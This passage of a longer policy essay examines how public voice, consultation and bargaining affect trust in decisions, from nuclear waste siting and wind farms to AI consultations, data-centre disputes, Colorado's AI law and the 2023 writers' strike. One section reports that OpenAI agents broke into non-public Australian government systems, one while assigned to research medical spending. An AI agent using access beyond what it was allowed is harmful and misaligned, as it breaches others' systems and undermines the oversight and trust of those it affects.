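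A difference of 8 points on a 90-point scale is real but modest, and many strong opponents must have scored well. More than 90% of the sample had at least some objection to GM food, so ignorance among the most extreme opponents can hardly explain opposition in general. The study also can't show that ignorance caused the opposition. A quiz about electrons and DNA doesn't measure what someone knows about how a seed company behaves. Scientific knowledge is still relevant to safety and health, though, which most people in a follow-up study gave as their main objection.

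People who already feel well informed have little reason to read an explanation. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that they may first need to discover what they don't know. This is another reason to distrust surveys in which people rate their own knowledge of AI.

The researchers found no clear relationship of this kind for climate change, where Americans' views depend heavily on party. GM food is not a partisan issue in the United States, but attitudes to AI companies have started to divide along party lines, so facts may have less effect on those attitudes in a few years than they would now.

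Learning made the American students friendlier and the 77 Britons more worried, most likely because they learned different things. The students studied settled science, while the Britons looked into an ongoing political argument a few years after the "mad cow disease" crisis had damaged trust in official advice. They found experts and interest groups disagreeing about risks that nobody could rule out. A public that looked into frontier AI today would have an experience much closer to that of the Britons. Lessons on how a language model predicts the next word might well make people less afraid of it, but they would soon find that experts disagree about where the technology is going.

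### What the sheep farmers knew

Brian Wynne's study of Cumbria after the Chernobyl accident shows what happened when the government explained a risk to farmers without consulting them. In June 1986 the British government stopped farmers in parts of the county from moving or slaughtering their sheep, and officials expected the restrictions to last about three weeks. They had assumed that radioactive caesium would become locked in the soil, as it does in lowland clay, but grass kept absorbing it from the acid, peaty soil of the hills. The government did not lift the last restrictions in Britain until 2012.

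The advice that followed was often useless, and a short conversation with a farmer could have prevented each mistake. Officials suggested keeping the sheep longer on the less contaminated valley grass, but the farmers needed that grass for the winter. One expert proposed feeding the animals straw, which hill sheep don't eat. Scientists tested a soil treatment by fencing sheep into small plots. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would lose condition there, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

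Asking the farmers probably would not have prevented the first error. They did not know how caesium behaves in peat either, and the error was in the scientists' own field. The scientists lost credibility because they had announced the three weeks with confidence and then had to keep changing the date. The farmers also lived close to the Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread contamination, and many suspected that the authorities were using Chernobyl to hide an older problem. Asking the farmers would have improved the advice, while admitting uncertainty would have protected the advisers' credibility. An authority can admit uncertainty through one-way communication alone.

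In *Who engages whom?*, Loureiro and Horta (2024) study two cases in a poor rural region of Portugal and argue that participation can become a means of one-way instruction when those at the top of a hierarchy keep control of decisions. Citizens are then formally involved but still have no say, which they call a democratic deficit. Their remedies include greater transparency, so even as critics of one-way communication they do not want authorities to explain less.

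### Nuclear waste and the right to refuse

Critics call the traditional way of choosing a site for an unpopular facility "decide, announce, defend". The United States used it for nuclear waste in 1987, when Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site it would study. Nevada fought the plan for decades. The state's governor vetoed it in 2002, Congress overrode him, and the Obama administration later abandoned the project. The country still has no permanent repository for its spent reactor fuel.

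Sweden began in a similar way, and local people protested against its test drilling in the 1980s. The company responsible for the waste then asked municipalities to volunteer. Storuman and Malå, in the north, agreed to preliminary studies but then voted no in referendums, and the company left. Östhammar and Oskarshamn, which already had nuclear plants, allowed detailed investigations. The company chose a site in Östhammar in 2009. The municipal council, which had the right to veto the repository, voted for it in 2020, and the government approved it in 2022. Finland also gave the host municipality a veto, and its site is also next to an existing nuclear plant.

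These cases suggest that giving people the power to refuse can lead to agreement where compulsion fails. It's less clear whether the procedure changed anyone's mind. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 100 suitable municipalities would accept a repository. A government that picks one at random has a 5% chance of choosing a willing host. A government that asks all 100 will find all five, even if nobody changes their mind. The Swedish company found its site in a place where nuclear power was familiar and provided jobs, so much of its success may have come from finding a community that was already willing.

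Giving a community a veto does not settle who should hold it. When the British government sought a volunteer community in Cumbria to host a nuclear waste disposal site, two borough councils wanted to continue, but the county council voted against it in 2013 and the search there stopped.

Offering people money to accept a facility can make them less willing to accept it. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate for a nuclear waste repository, and 50.8% said they would accept it. When the same people were asked again, but told that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, acceptance fell to 24.6%. Raising the offer made almost no difference.

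Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argued that many villagers had been willing to accept the repository as a civic duty, and that offering money turned the duty into a transaction. Very few of those who turned down the offer said it made the repository sound more dangerous. But the question was hypothetical, and when the village actually voted in 1994, it accepted the repository under a plan that included compensation for the community. Voters in the surrounding canton, Nidwalden, then blocked the project in 1995 and again in 2002.

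The survey does not show that compensation never works. People may see a payment as a bribe if a distant parliament announces it, but as fair treatment if their own community negotiated it. This explanation is a guess, because the survey compared payment with no payment and did not vary who decided on it.

### Living near a wind farm

In 2016 researchers led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveyed 1,705 people across the United States who lived within five miles of a large wind turbine. Only 8% had a negative attitude to their local project, but the figure rose to 25% among those within half a mile, so the overall average understates how common negative attitudes are among the nearest residents.

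People who thought the planning process had been fair were more positive about the result. Jeremy Firestone and colleagues analysed the answers of residents who had known about their local wind project before construction. Three things predicted a belief that the process was fair: an open and transparent developer, a community that could influence the outcome, and a say in the planning. Transparency had the largest effect. Transparency and influence were also associated with a better attitude to the turbines, even after allowing for views on wind energy in general and on how the turbines looked.

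This gives some support to both sides of the argument, because it suggests that explanation and influence each contribute something. But people's feelings about the turbines may colour their memories of the planning, a weakness that Esaiasson and colleagues warned about. The survey also covered only completed wind farms, so it missed places where neighbours were angry enough to stop a project.

### How much of this applies to a frontier model

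A repository and a model release differ in ways that matter for consent:

| Decision | Can anyone list those affected beforehand? | Can they refuse? | Can the developer go elsewhere? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear waste repository | Mostly, though the boundary is disputed | Yes, where the law gives them a veto | Yes |
| Wind farm | Mostly | Sometimes, through planning permission | Yes |
| GM crop | Partly: nearby farmers, but also anyone who eats | Shoppers can, if food carries a label | Partly |
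| Release of a frontier model | No | Users can, but a worker whom it replaces can't | No |

The strongest evidence for a recognised voice comes from siting decisions, where the analogy with releasing a model is also weakest. Sweden could respect a refusal in Malå because Östhammar was willing. If translators refuse to accept a new model, the developer can't release it only where there are no translators. Giving every affected group a veto would stop nearly every release, but if no group had one, they would all lack the power that made the Swedish offer credible. The analogy works much better for data centres, which have neighbours and could be built elsewhere.

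GM crops are a closer match for the AI model itself. The decision was national, the effects could spread beyond the planted fields, and companies the public distrusted stood to profit. But British ministers could license maize and reject oilseed rape, because each crop needed approval for a particular use. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and in the United States no official has to approve it. Consumers could also refuse to buy GM food. Supermarkets had already stopped selling a GM tomato paste before the debate began, which probably worried seed companies more than the public's feedback did. People can boycott a chatbot too, but that does little for someone whose employer has bought it.

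The Cumbrian case probably transfers best to AI, because it doesn't depend on a boundary or a veto. A developer that wants to know how a model will fail in a hospital ward or a benefits office can ask the nurses and claimants, even if it can't identify everyone the model will affect.

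## Consultations, company-run exercises and public accounts of incidents

Governments and AI companies have asked the public about AI many times. They usually choose the question, decide whom to tell about it, and keep the final decision. Most people who have any say in AI governance get it through these exercises, but organisers have rarely checked whether taking part affects trust.

### Three governments ask for comments

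*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three government consultations. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about AI models whose weights anyone can download. Colombia's science ministry asked about a draft plan for adopting AI, and Australia's industry department asked how to make AI safe and responsible.

| Country | Open for comments | Written responses | Responses per million people (approximate) | Largest group of respondents |
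| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 20 February–27 March 2024 | 326 | 1 | Individuals (74%) |
| Colombia | 29 January–6 February 2024 | 73 | 1.4 | Academics (58%) |
| Australia | 1 June–4 August 2023 | 510 | 19 | Individuals (36% of the published responses) |

The problem with these consultations is that none of the three governments did much to find a good cross-section of the people concerned. A few hundred replies from such a group could be plenty. Aaronson and Moreno object that less than 1% of the population responded in each country, but this is the wrong standard, because 1% of Americans would be more than three million people, and no agency could read that many comments.

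The NTIA announced its consultation in the government's official journal and at think tanks in Washington. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Aaronson and Moreno describe the respondents as insiders, which is plausible but hard to check, since 81 of the 241 individuals were anonymous. Colombia gave people just over a week to respond and did not attach the draft plan to its call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it.

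Australia made more effort, allowing two months and holding roundtables and an online town hall with a total attendance of 549. The consultation overlapped with a royal commission's report on Robodebt, a scheme that used algorithms to unlawfully demand money from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made people more willing to take part.

The governments also differed in what they did with the comments. A senior American official said that the NTIA had "listened to concerns" but did not say what they were, and Aaronson and Moreno found that the agency's report did not show how the comments had influenced it. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and used them, but the final plan kept the draft's structure and content and did not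 identify any changes. Australia published an account of what it had heard and how it would respond. For instance, it set up a temporary group of expert advisers in response to submissions in favour of specialised oversight.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the governments was truly responsive. That seems too harsh on Australia, because a government that has to answer people doesn't necessarily have to agree with them. However, the only new seats Australia created were for experts.

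Consultations can also influence an agency in ways that nobody outside it can see. The NTIA's July 2024 report advised against restricting open models for the time being, and many of the anonymous commenters had strongly favoured open models. The commenters had no way to tell whether their comments had persuaded the agency or it had already been leaning that way. The agency could have solved this problem with little effort by explaining what it made of each main argument.

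Aaronson and Moreno argue that consultations like these are unlikely to build trust. They did not measure trust, but they cite an OECD study in which only 32% of people across member countries thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. People who expect so little may not be very disappointed when officials ignore them, but they also have little reason to respond.

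### What AI companies have asked the public

In late 2022 AI companies seem to have been doing even less than governments. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people, nine of them practitioners at AI companies, about public participation in commercial AI laboratories. Although the researchers had sought out people interested in the subject, most did not feel able to describe what their own organisation did about it. When companies consulted outsiders, they usually asked experts for feedback on a product. Groves and colleagues concluded that participants got no power to make decisions.

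The interviewees gave practical reasons for this. Participation was expensive, nobody was clearly responsible for it, and companies didn't reward the staff who organised it. General-purpose models made participation harder because it was unclear how they would affect people. One interviewee recalled an open-ended discussion of AI's benefits and harms that the company did not find useful. Another, whose project had enough money, had to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants.

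This study was small and is now almost four years old. AI companies have since run much larger exercises and published the details, although the interviewees had said companies had little incentive to do so.

In May 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would design ways for the public to help set rules for AI systems. OpenAI suggested questions such as how far an assistant should adapt to its user's preferences, and said from the start that the results would not be binding. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners tested methods such as deliberation by video and software for finding positions on which opposing groups agree. OpenAI still decided its own rules, and the clearest result of the grants was a new "collective alignment" team at the company to collect public input.

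That work led to a more concrete exercise in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to requests that involved a conflict of values, and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, staff made some changes to the document and published their reasons for rejecting or postponing others. For example, OpenAI decided not to relax its limits on political messages tailored to particular audiences, because it was worried about large-scale targeting.

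In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which they asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants were broadly representative of the country in age, gender, income and region, and they produced 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. The researchers kept the statements with broad support, merged similar ones, and turned the result into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its content overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself.

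The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The models were about equally capable, and the one trained on the public's constitution was less biased in tests covering nine social categories.

This was a research project, and Anthropic did not replace its product with the public's model. But it adopted one of the project's principles, on respecting disabled people's rights, for the Claude 3 models released in March 2024. When Anthropic published a completely new constitution in January 2026, it said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude.

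A company can easily adopt a public proposal that it already agrees with, so the half of the public constitution that overlapped with Anthropic's own can't show whether the public had any influence. The ideas that Anthropic had not already included are a better test. It announced that one of them had gone into a product, which is some influence, but not much.

The project also set aside statements that divided the participants, such as those about individual liberty and the common good. That makes sense for a list of shared principles, but a chatbot still has to answer questions on which people disagree, and Anthropic had to decide without the public's help how it should answer them.

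### How much of a voice these exercises gave

The table rates the six exercises on the three parts of a recognised voice.

| Exercise | Standing | Reply | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States consultation | Anyone could comment | Weak: a general acknowledgement | Unclear |
| Colombian consultation | Anyone could comment, but only for about a week | Weak: a general claim to have used the comments | None visible |
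| Australian consultation | Anyone could comment or join the events the government held | Good: a published response to the main concerns | Some: an expert group |
| OpenAI's grants | The ten teams chose whom to involve | Partial: OpenAI published general lessons | Indirect: a new team and a later exercise |
| OpenAI's Model Spec exercise | OpenAI chose the participants | Good: reasons for rejecting or postponing some proposals | Some: changes to the document |
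| Anthropic's constitution project | Anthropic and its partner chose the participants | Partial: published results, but no answer to each unused proposal | Small: one principle in a product |

These ratings are judgements, and "good" means good only by the standards of such exercises. Like Meta's forums, the companies' exercises gave no affected group a recognised place of its own. A translator could take part as one of a thousand Americans, but no one represented translators.

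None of the six exercises measured trust in the organiser. The closest result comes from OpenAI's grants, where many of the teams reported that their participants became more hopeful about the public's ability to help guide AI. But a person could become more hopeful about that and still think OpenAI was the wrong company to be in charge.

### Are companies just looking for legitimacy?

Cohen and Suzor, who want outsiders to be able to contest companies' decisions, note that critics often see company consultations as attempts to gain legitimacy. Some laboratory staff interviewed by Groves and colleagues had similar worries. One parodied the attitude as "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." Two others used the term "participation washing", meaning the use of participation to make a company look good.

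Defenders of these exercises reply that advisory input is better than none, and that companies need practice before they can consult the public well. These are good arguments. Interviewees told Groves and colleagues that many practitioners lacked the skills for long-term work with the public. The grants paid ten teams to develop methods for such work, and the Model Spec exercise was a clear improvement on the grants. Anthropic also found that a model trained on the public's principles was about as capable as one trained on the company's own, which removed one possible excuse for ignoring the public.

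But although building capacity is a good reason to run a non-binding trial in 2023, it becomes a weaker reason with each exercise, and is much weaker several years later. A company that is preparing to share some power should eventually be able to name a decision it will share.

Asking for advice doesn't always help the company, either. The Belgian experiment on minipublics suggested that an authority can lose support when it asks for advice and then rejects it. AI companies have probably avoided this backlash so far because few people have heard of their exercises, which also means the exercises can't have won them much legitimacy.

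A company's motives are hard to know, so it is more useful to look at how it responds when the public disagrees with it. OpenAI did fairly well in its 2025 exercise because it published proposals it had decided not to adopt, with its reasons, when it could have left them out. But it limited the exercise to how its models should answer, so participants had no say in whether it should release a model or how soon it should tell people when a model harmed them.

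Most of Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought some kind of regulation could give companies a reason to involve the public, though one expected companies to look for ways around it. Two suggested learning from American medical-device regulation, which they said requires patient involvement. A similar rule for AI would at least stop companies from deciding for themselves whether to consult the public.

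### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Most of the anger was about how long OpenAI took to tell anyone about it.

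The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent gained access to the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
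| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed that the website had a weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister told the public | 97 |

OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told the Australian government. It emailed an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, and the agency didn't notice the message until the following afternoon. According to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the way OpenAI gave notice "unacceptable".

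For the last 14 of the 97 days, a government agency had the email and the public did not know about the breach. The documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce it before the government was ready to. Officials had a reason to wait, since they weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September.

OpenAI gave a similar reason for its own delay. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said it had learned that it was better to tell people something, "even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers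 directly, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts.

Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. The main weakness of voluntary disclosure is that a company that reports its own failure faces bad headlines and a hearing, which it might have avoided by saying nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents. Jose, in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, reports that both acknowledged they could currently choose whether to notify.

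### Who could question OpenAI

The hearing gave Australia's elected representatives a proper chance to question OpenAI. The committee's 12 members came from the government, the opposition and outside the main parties. The committee already existed when the breach became public, and its inquiry covered AI more generally. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear and that Kwon began with an apology.

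Ordinary Australians could watch the hearing but not ask questions. Organised groups had more access, because the committee planned to hear from unions, academics, artists, AI safety organisations and others over four days. Music and media bodies discussed copyright. Questioning by elected politicians may be enough for a breach that apparently exposed no personal information. The researchers who had relied on the website probably had the clearest loss, because the government closed it and moved the data elsewhere.

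Redress was unlikely. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article on a news aggregator, says that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI will probably not face consequences. If the agent had opened patient records, the patients would also have depended on OpenAI to decide when to tell the government.

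The hearing does better on influence. A week later, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate government review and promised a regulator that could impose large penalties. He said the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, says the review only asked the government to consider it. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

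These promises contrast with the results of Australia's earlier consultation. After asking the public about AI in 2023, the government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses in 2024, then left them out of its national AI plan in December 2025. Information Age says the breach gave the government "more fuel" for legislation, so it probably wasn't the only reason the government returned to the idea of binding rules. Still, the seven weeks of scandal seem to have done more to move the government towards such rules than the two years of consultation did. The influence came from politicians who could threaten to pass a law, and affected groups played only a small part.

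OpenAI also seems to have changed its behaviour. Kwon said that when another of the company's agents hacked a New South Wales government system shortly before the hearing, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

The hearing rates well on reply, because a senior executive had to answer questions in public. It also rates well on influence, though legislators held most of it. Its rating for standing depends on whether elected politicians can speak for the people affected. That is a reasonable assumption for Medicare's users as a whole, but less so for a small group with a distinct loss.

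Kwon said OpenAI had "work to do to rebuild trust with the Australian people". The available polling doesn't show whether his apology helped. In an August survey cited by The Straits Times, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, but they did not yet know about the breach. A repeat survey now could not separate the effects of the breach, the delay and the apology, because the public learned of all three within two weeks. A fall in trust would not necessarily mean that the explanation had failed, either. Australians had just learned that OpenAI had kept the breach from their government for at least four weeks, and by O'Neill's standard some of them would have been right to trust it less.

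## Disputes in which affected groups could bargain

Legislators could pressure OpenAI in Sydney because they could also pass a law binding it. Some affected groups have leverage of their own. A town can refuse planning permission, advocacy groups can delay a bill, and workers can strike. In these disputes, the decision-maker has to persuade at least some of the people it is talking to or face consequences for failing.

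### Tucson's refusal

In 2025 the developer Beale Infrastructure wanted to build Project Blue, a large data-centre complex, on county land outside Tucson, Arizona. The county's supervisors approved the sale in June by three votes to two. Beale also needed the city to annex the site, which would have given it access to city water. City officials and the developer published information about the plan and answered questions at crowded public meetings that summer. Many residents stayed hostile, partly because non-disclosure agreements had kept the data centre's intended user secret. On 6 August the city council voted unanimously against the project.

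Beale then went back to the county with an air-cooled design that needed far less water. Andrés Cano, a county supervisor who opposed the new agreement, warned that such deals take away residents' right to say yes or no.

The information campaign failed, but it is a poor test of honest explanation because the developer withheld information that people wanted. The council's refusal achieved more, since Beale lost access to the city's water and had to change the design. The refusal did not settle whether a data centre would be built there, because the city had no say over county land.

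### How often opponents stop a project

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), the nearest thing to a systematic count, reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. That roughly matched the whole of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one.

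These figures show that opposition is common and can be costly, but they give little indication of how often it succeeds. The published total combines cancelled projects with delayed ones, and a short delay may barely affect a developer. The total is also published without the number of projects that went ahead without trouble, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. A few huge projects may also dominate the totals. Data Center Watch valued the projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025 at $98 billion. If the dollar total for 2025 was close to $130 billion, that quarter accounted for about 75% of it.

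### What Lancaster got

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises a community specific things in connection with a project. The city of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated one with Chirisa Technology Parks, which is developing two data-centre campuses there. City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* lists the main terms:

- **Noise:** the campuses may not exceed existing noise levels at nearby homes and parks, and the owners must test this before and after they open.
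- **Water:** each campus may use 20,000 gallons a day. The previous user averaged at least 100,000.
- **Electricity:** all of it must be clean, although the owners may sign contracts for less if they make significant payments into a city clean-energy fund.
- **Money:** the owners will pay $10 million into that fund and $10 million into another for economic development, in instalments as they finance and open the buildings.
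- **Information:** the owners must run a public website that takes complaints, and report to the city council on clean energy every April.

If the owners break one of the agreement's non-financial promises and don't correct the problem within 30 to 60 days, the city can go to court and may get an order to stop operations. If they miss a payment, the city can draw the money from a letter of credit. Anyone who buys the property takes on the same obligations.

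This is much stronger than a company's promise to listen, but the city negotiated the agreement and residents are not a party to it. *Powering Progress*, a World Resources Institute guide, distinguishes public agreements like this one from private agreements, which a coalition of residents, unions or environmental groups signs directly with the developer. A Lancaster resident who thinks the noise limit is too weak has to persuade the council, as she would without an agreement.

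Lancaster's openness is also unusual. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, spent months looking for similar contracts. FAS's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* reports that only Lancaster's was both fully executed and publicly posted, and that the researchers could obtain some of the others only through public-records requests. Many of the agreements concentrated on money and taxes. Local officials often negotiate with developers under non-disclosure agreements, so the people who are supposed to benefit may not know what their representatives are asking for. FAS found that even Lancaster's contract left much of the detail to plans the developer would submit later.

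An ordinary zoning rule may therefore give residents more of a voice than a benefits agreement does. The public can comment before a town adopts the rule, which then applies to every data centre that fits its definition. A benefits agreement covers one project, and officials can negotiate it with less public comment, but a town can use it to get promises that its existing rules don't require.

### Why a developer agrees to pay

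Capacity, a trade publication, describes an agreement that requires a developer to pay its host community $169.9 million over 25 years, or about $6.8 million a year. A calculation with invented figures shows why a developer might agree to that.

Suppose a project would earn its developer $200 million, but there is a 30% chance that the council will refuse permission. That risk costs the developer an average of 0.30 × $200 million = $60 million, so it would gain by paying anything up to $60 million for an agreement that removed the risk. Suppose also that the noise and traffic would do $5 million of harm to the neighbours. Any payment between $5 million and $60 million would then leave both sides better off than if the council refused.

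If an information campaign cuts the chance of refusal to 20%, the most the developer would pay falls to $40 million. Explanation and bargaining can thus work against each other, because a community that has come to trust the developer is less able to demand money. If the council has no power to refuse, the developer has no financial reason to pay anything, although the neighbours suffer the same harm.

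*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), an article from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, supports benefits agreements but makes the same qualification, that their success depends on bargaining power, which some communities have more of than others. Who proposes the payment may also matter, as it may have in the Swiss dispute over nuclear waste.

### The closed room in Colorado

Colorado's dispute was over its 2024 AI act, which would have required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent algorithms from discriminating. Technology companies said it was unworkable. Legislators failed to agree on changes in 2025, then postponed the act from February to June 2026.

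Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the act reluctantly, convened a working group in October 2025. It was to have 18 members, drawn from AI developers, organisations that use AI, and labour and advocacy groups, according to the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* (2025). Coltrain and Klamann's *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* lists among the participants Loren Furman of the Chamber, Anaya Robinson of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado, Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project and Adam Burrows, a venture capitalist. Hospitals and school districts also had representatives, according to Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines*.

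No legislators took part. StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state’s 2024 law* quotes Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 act, as saying this was deliberate, because of the state's open-meetings laws. The public could not watch most of the discussion. A person turned down for a flat by an algorithm had to rely on an advocacy group to speak for her.

After 11 drafts, the group announced unanimous support for a framework on 17 March 2026. Nearly every member also voted for "targeted revisions", so their support was qualified. The table shows the bargain as enacted.

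| Side | What it gave up | What it got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer, civil-rights and labour groups | The duty to take care to prevent discrimination, along with compulsory risk programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general | Notice when AI materially influences an important decision, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse one, correction of false data, and human review in some cases |
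| Business and technology groups | The chance of having no such law at all | An end to the preventive duties, no new right for individuals to sue, and time to correct a violation before the state acts |

Who conceded more depends on the starting point. Businesses accepted several duties they would not have had without a law, but relative to the 2024 act, nearly all the concessions came from the consumer side. The advocates took part in the bargaining and had effective influence, and the resulting law is based mainly on explanation. In *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (Woodruff, 2026), Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, complains that the new one "just tells you" that a machine has made a decision.

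### Who held the leverage in Colorado

In March both sides had reasons to settle. Without a deal, the 2024 act would take effect at the end of June, which businesses wanted to avoid. But legislators had already postponed the act once, so the advocates could not count on it taking effect then. Businesses could also threaten to leave. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) notes that some people blamed the act for the technology company Palantir's decision in February to move its headquarters to Miami.

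The advocates' position then got much worse. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department sided with the company. StateScoop (2026) quotes a joint motion in which Colorado's attorney general said he did not intend to enforce the act, or any replacement, until he had finished making the rules for it. By the time legislators voted, the threat that had led businesses to negotiate had largely gone.

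The deal nevertheless moved slightly towards consumers. Woodruff describes the bill as virtually identical to the group's draft, except that the sponsors cut the time companies have to correct a violation from 90 days to 60 and made this grace period expire in 2030. The agreement may have held because members had promised to defend it, or because Rodriguez had enough power as majority leader to insist on the change.

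The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Governor Polis signed the bill on 14 May, and it takes effect in January 2027.

### Two kinds of acceptance

The official record of the first hearing, the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), lists 23 witnesses. Twelve supported the bill, ten wanted to amend it, one was neutral and none opposed it. The supporters included Robinson and Molina, who had both taken part in the negotiations, and Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, another member of the group. Fox said every side had made concessions and asked legislators not to disturb the balance.

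Those who asked for amendments included a communications workers' local, a regional labour council and Consumer Reports, but also two business groups and Furman. Membership of the group therefore doesn't neatly separate the satisfied from the dissatisfied. Polis may also have chosen members who were already willing to compromise.

The state's union federation accepted the law more reluctantly. TSS Colorado's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing* quotes the federation's director, Dennis Dougherty, telling legislators, "This may be the best we can do right now." He added that the law did not properly protect workers and that other states should not copy it. A day later, Democratic representative Javier Mabrey promised to return with stronger protections in 2027.

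Dougherty did not try to stop the bill, so anyone counting opponents would record him as having accepted it. But someone can give up a fight because he expects to lose, without thinking the process was fair or the decision rightful. The Colorado AFL-CIO had been suspicious from the start. In *Saboteur*, it accused Polis of spending his time during the 2025 talks with technology companies and business instead of working with advocates for workers and consumers.

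All of this concerns professional lobbyists. Stanford had asked some ordinary Coloradans about the 2024 act in a deliberative poll, but nobody seems to have asked the public whether it accepted the replacement.

### The writers' strike

Unions can bargain over AI without waiting for a legislature. The best-known example is the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers. In its 2023 negotiations, it asked the Hollywood studios to agree not to use AI to write or rewrite scripts, treat AI output as source material, or train AI on writers' work.

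According to the guild's published account of the talks, the studios rejected this and offered annual meetings to discuss new technology. The writers began a strike on 2 May that lasted 148 days. The contract that ended it gave them most of what they had asked for on AI:

- AI cannot count as a writer, and its output cannot reduce a writer's credit or pay.
- A studio cannot require a writer to use AI. A writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees.
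- A studio must tell writers when it gives them material that AI has produced.
- On training, the two sides did not agree on a ban. The guild kept the right to argue that using writers' work in this way is unlawful or breaks the contract.

The contract also provided for meetings about AI at least twice a year if the guild asked for them. Members approved the contract with 99% of the vote (8,435 to 90).

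The writers had accepted a compromise. The guild estimated that its original proposals were worth $429 million a year, the studios' offer before the strike $86 million, and the final package $233 million. The writers therefore got a little over half the money they wanted and no ban on AI training. The contract ran only until 1 May 2026, so they knew when they could next negotiate over training.

Members voted on the whole package, which included higher pay, minimum staffing and bonuses for successful streaming shows. A writer who thought the AI terms were weak but needed to get back to work had good reason to vote yes. We therefore cannot tell from the 99% yes vote how many were content with the AI terms.

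Hollywood's actors struck against the same studios as the writers in 2023. In December, the actors' union approved its contract with 78% of the vote, 21 points below the writers' result. Many opponents disliked the contract's AI terms, which let studios create digital replicas of performers if they consented and were paid. Both unions had spoken for their members and had shut down production, so the gap more likely reflects what they won than how far the studios had listened. However, writers and actors do different work, and only 38% of eligible actors voted.

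### What made people accept the result

A group that can block a decision usually gets a hearing and often gets better terms. If its members then accept the decision, the reason could be their power to block it, the hearing, or the better terms.

The writers' case gives the clearest evidence that a hearing alone may not be enough. The studios first offered regular meetings on AI and no commitments, which is close to a pure hearing, and the writers went on strike. The two sides were also far apart on pay, so the strike is not a clean test. But it is consistent with the experiment in which people who were interviewed at length by an AI felt heard but did not clearly become more willing to comply.

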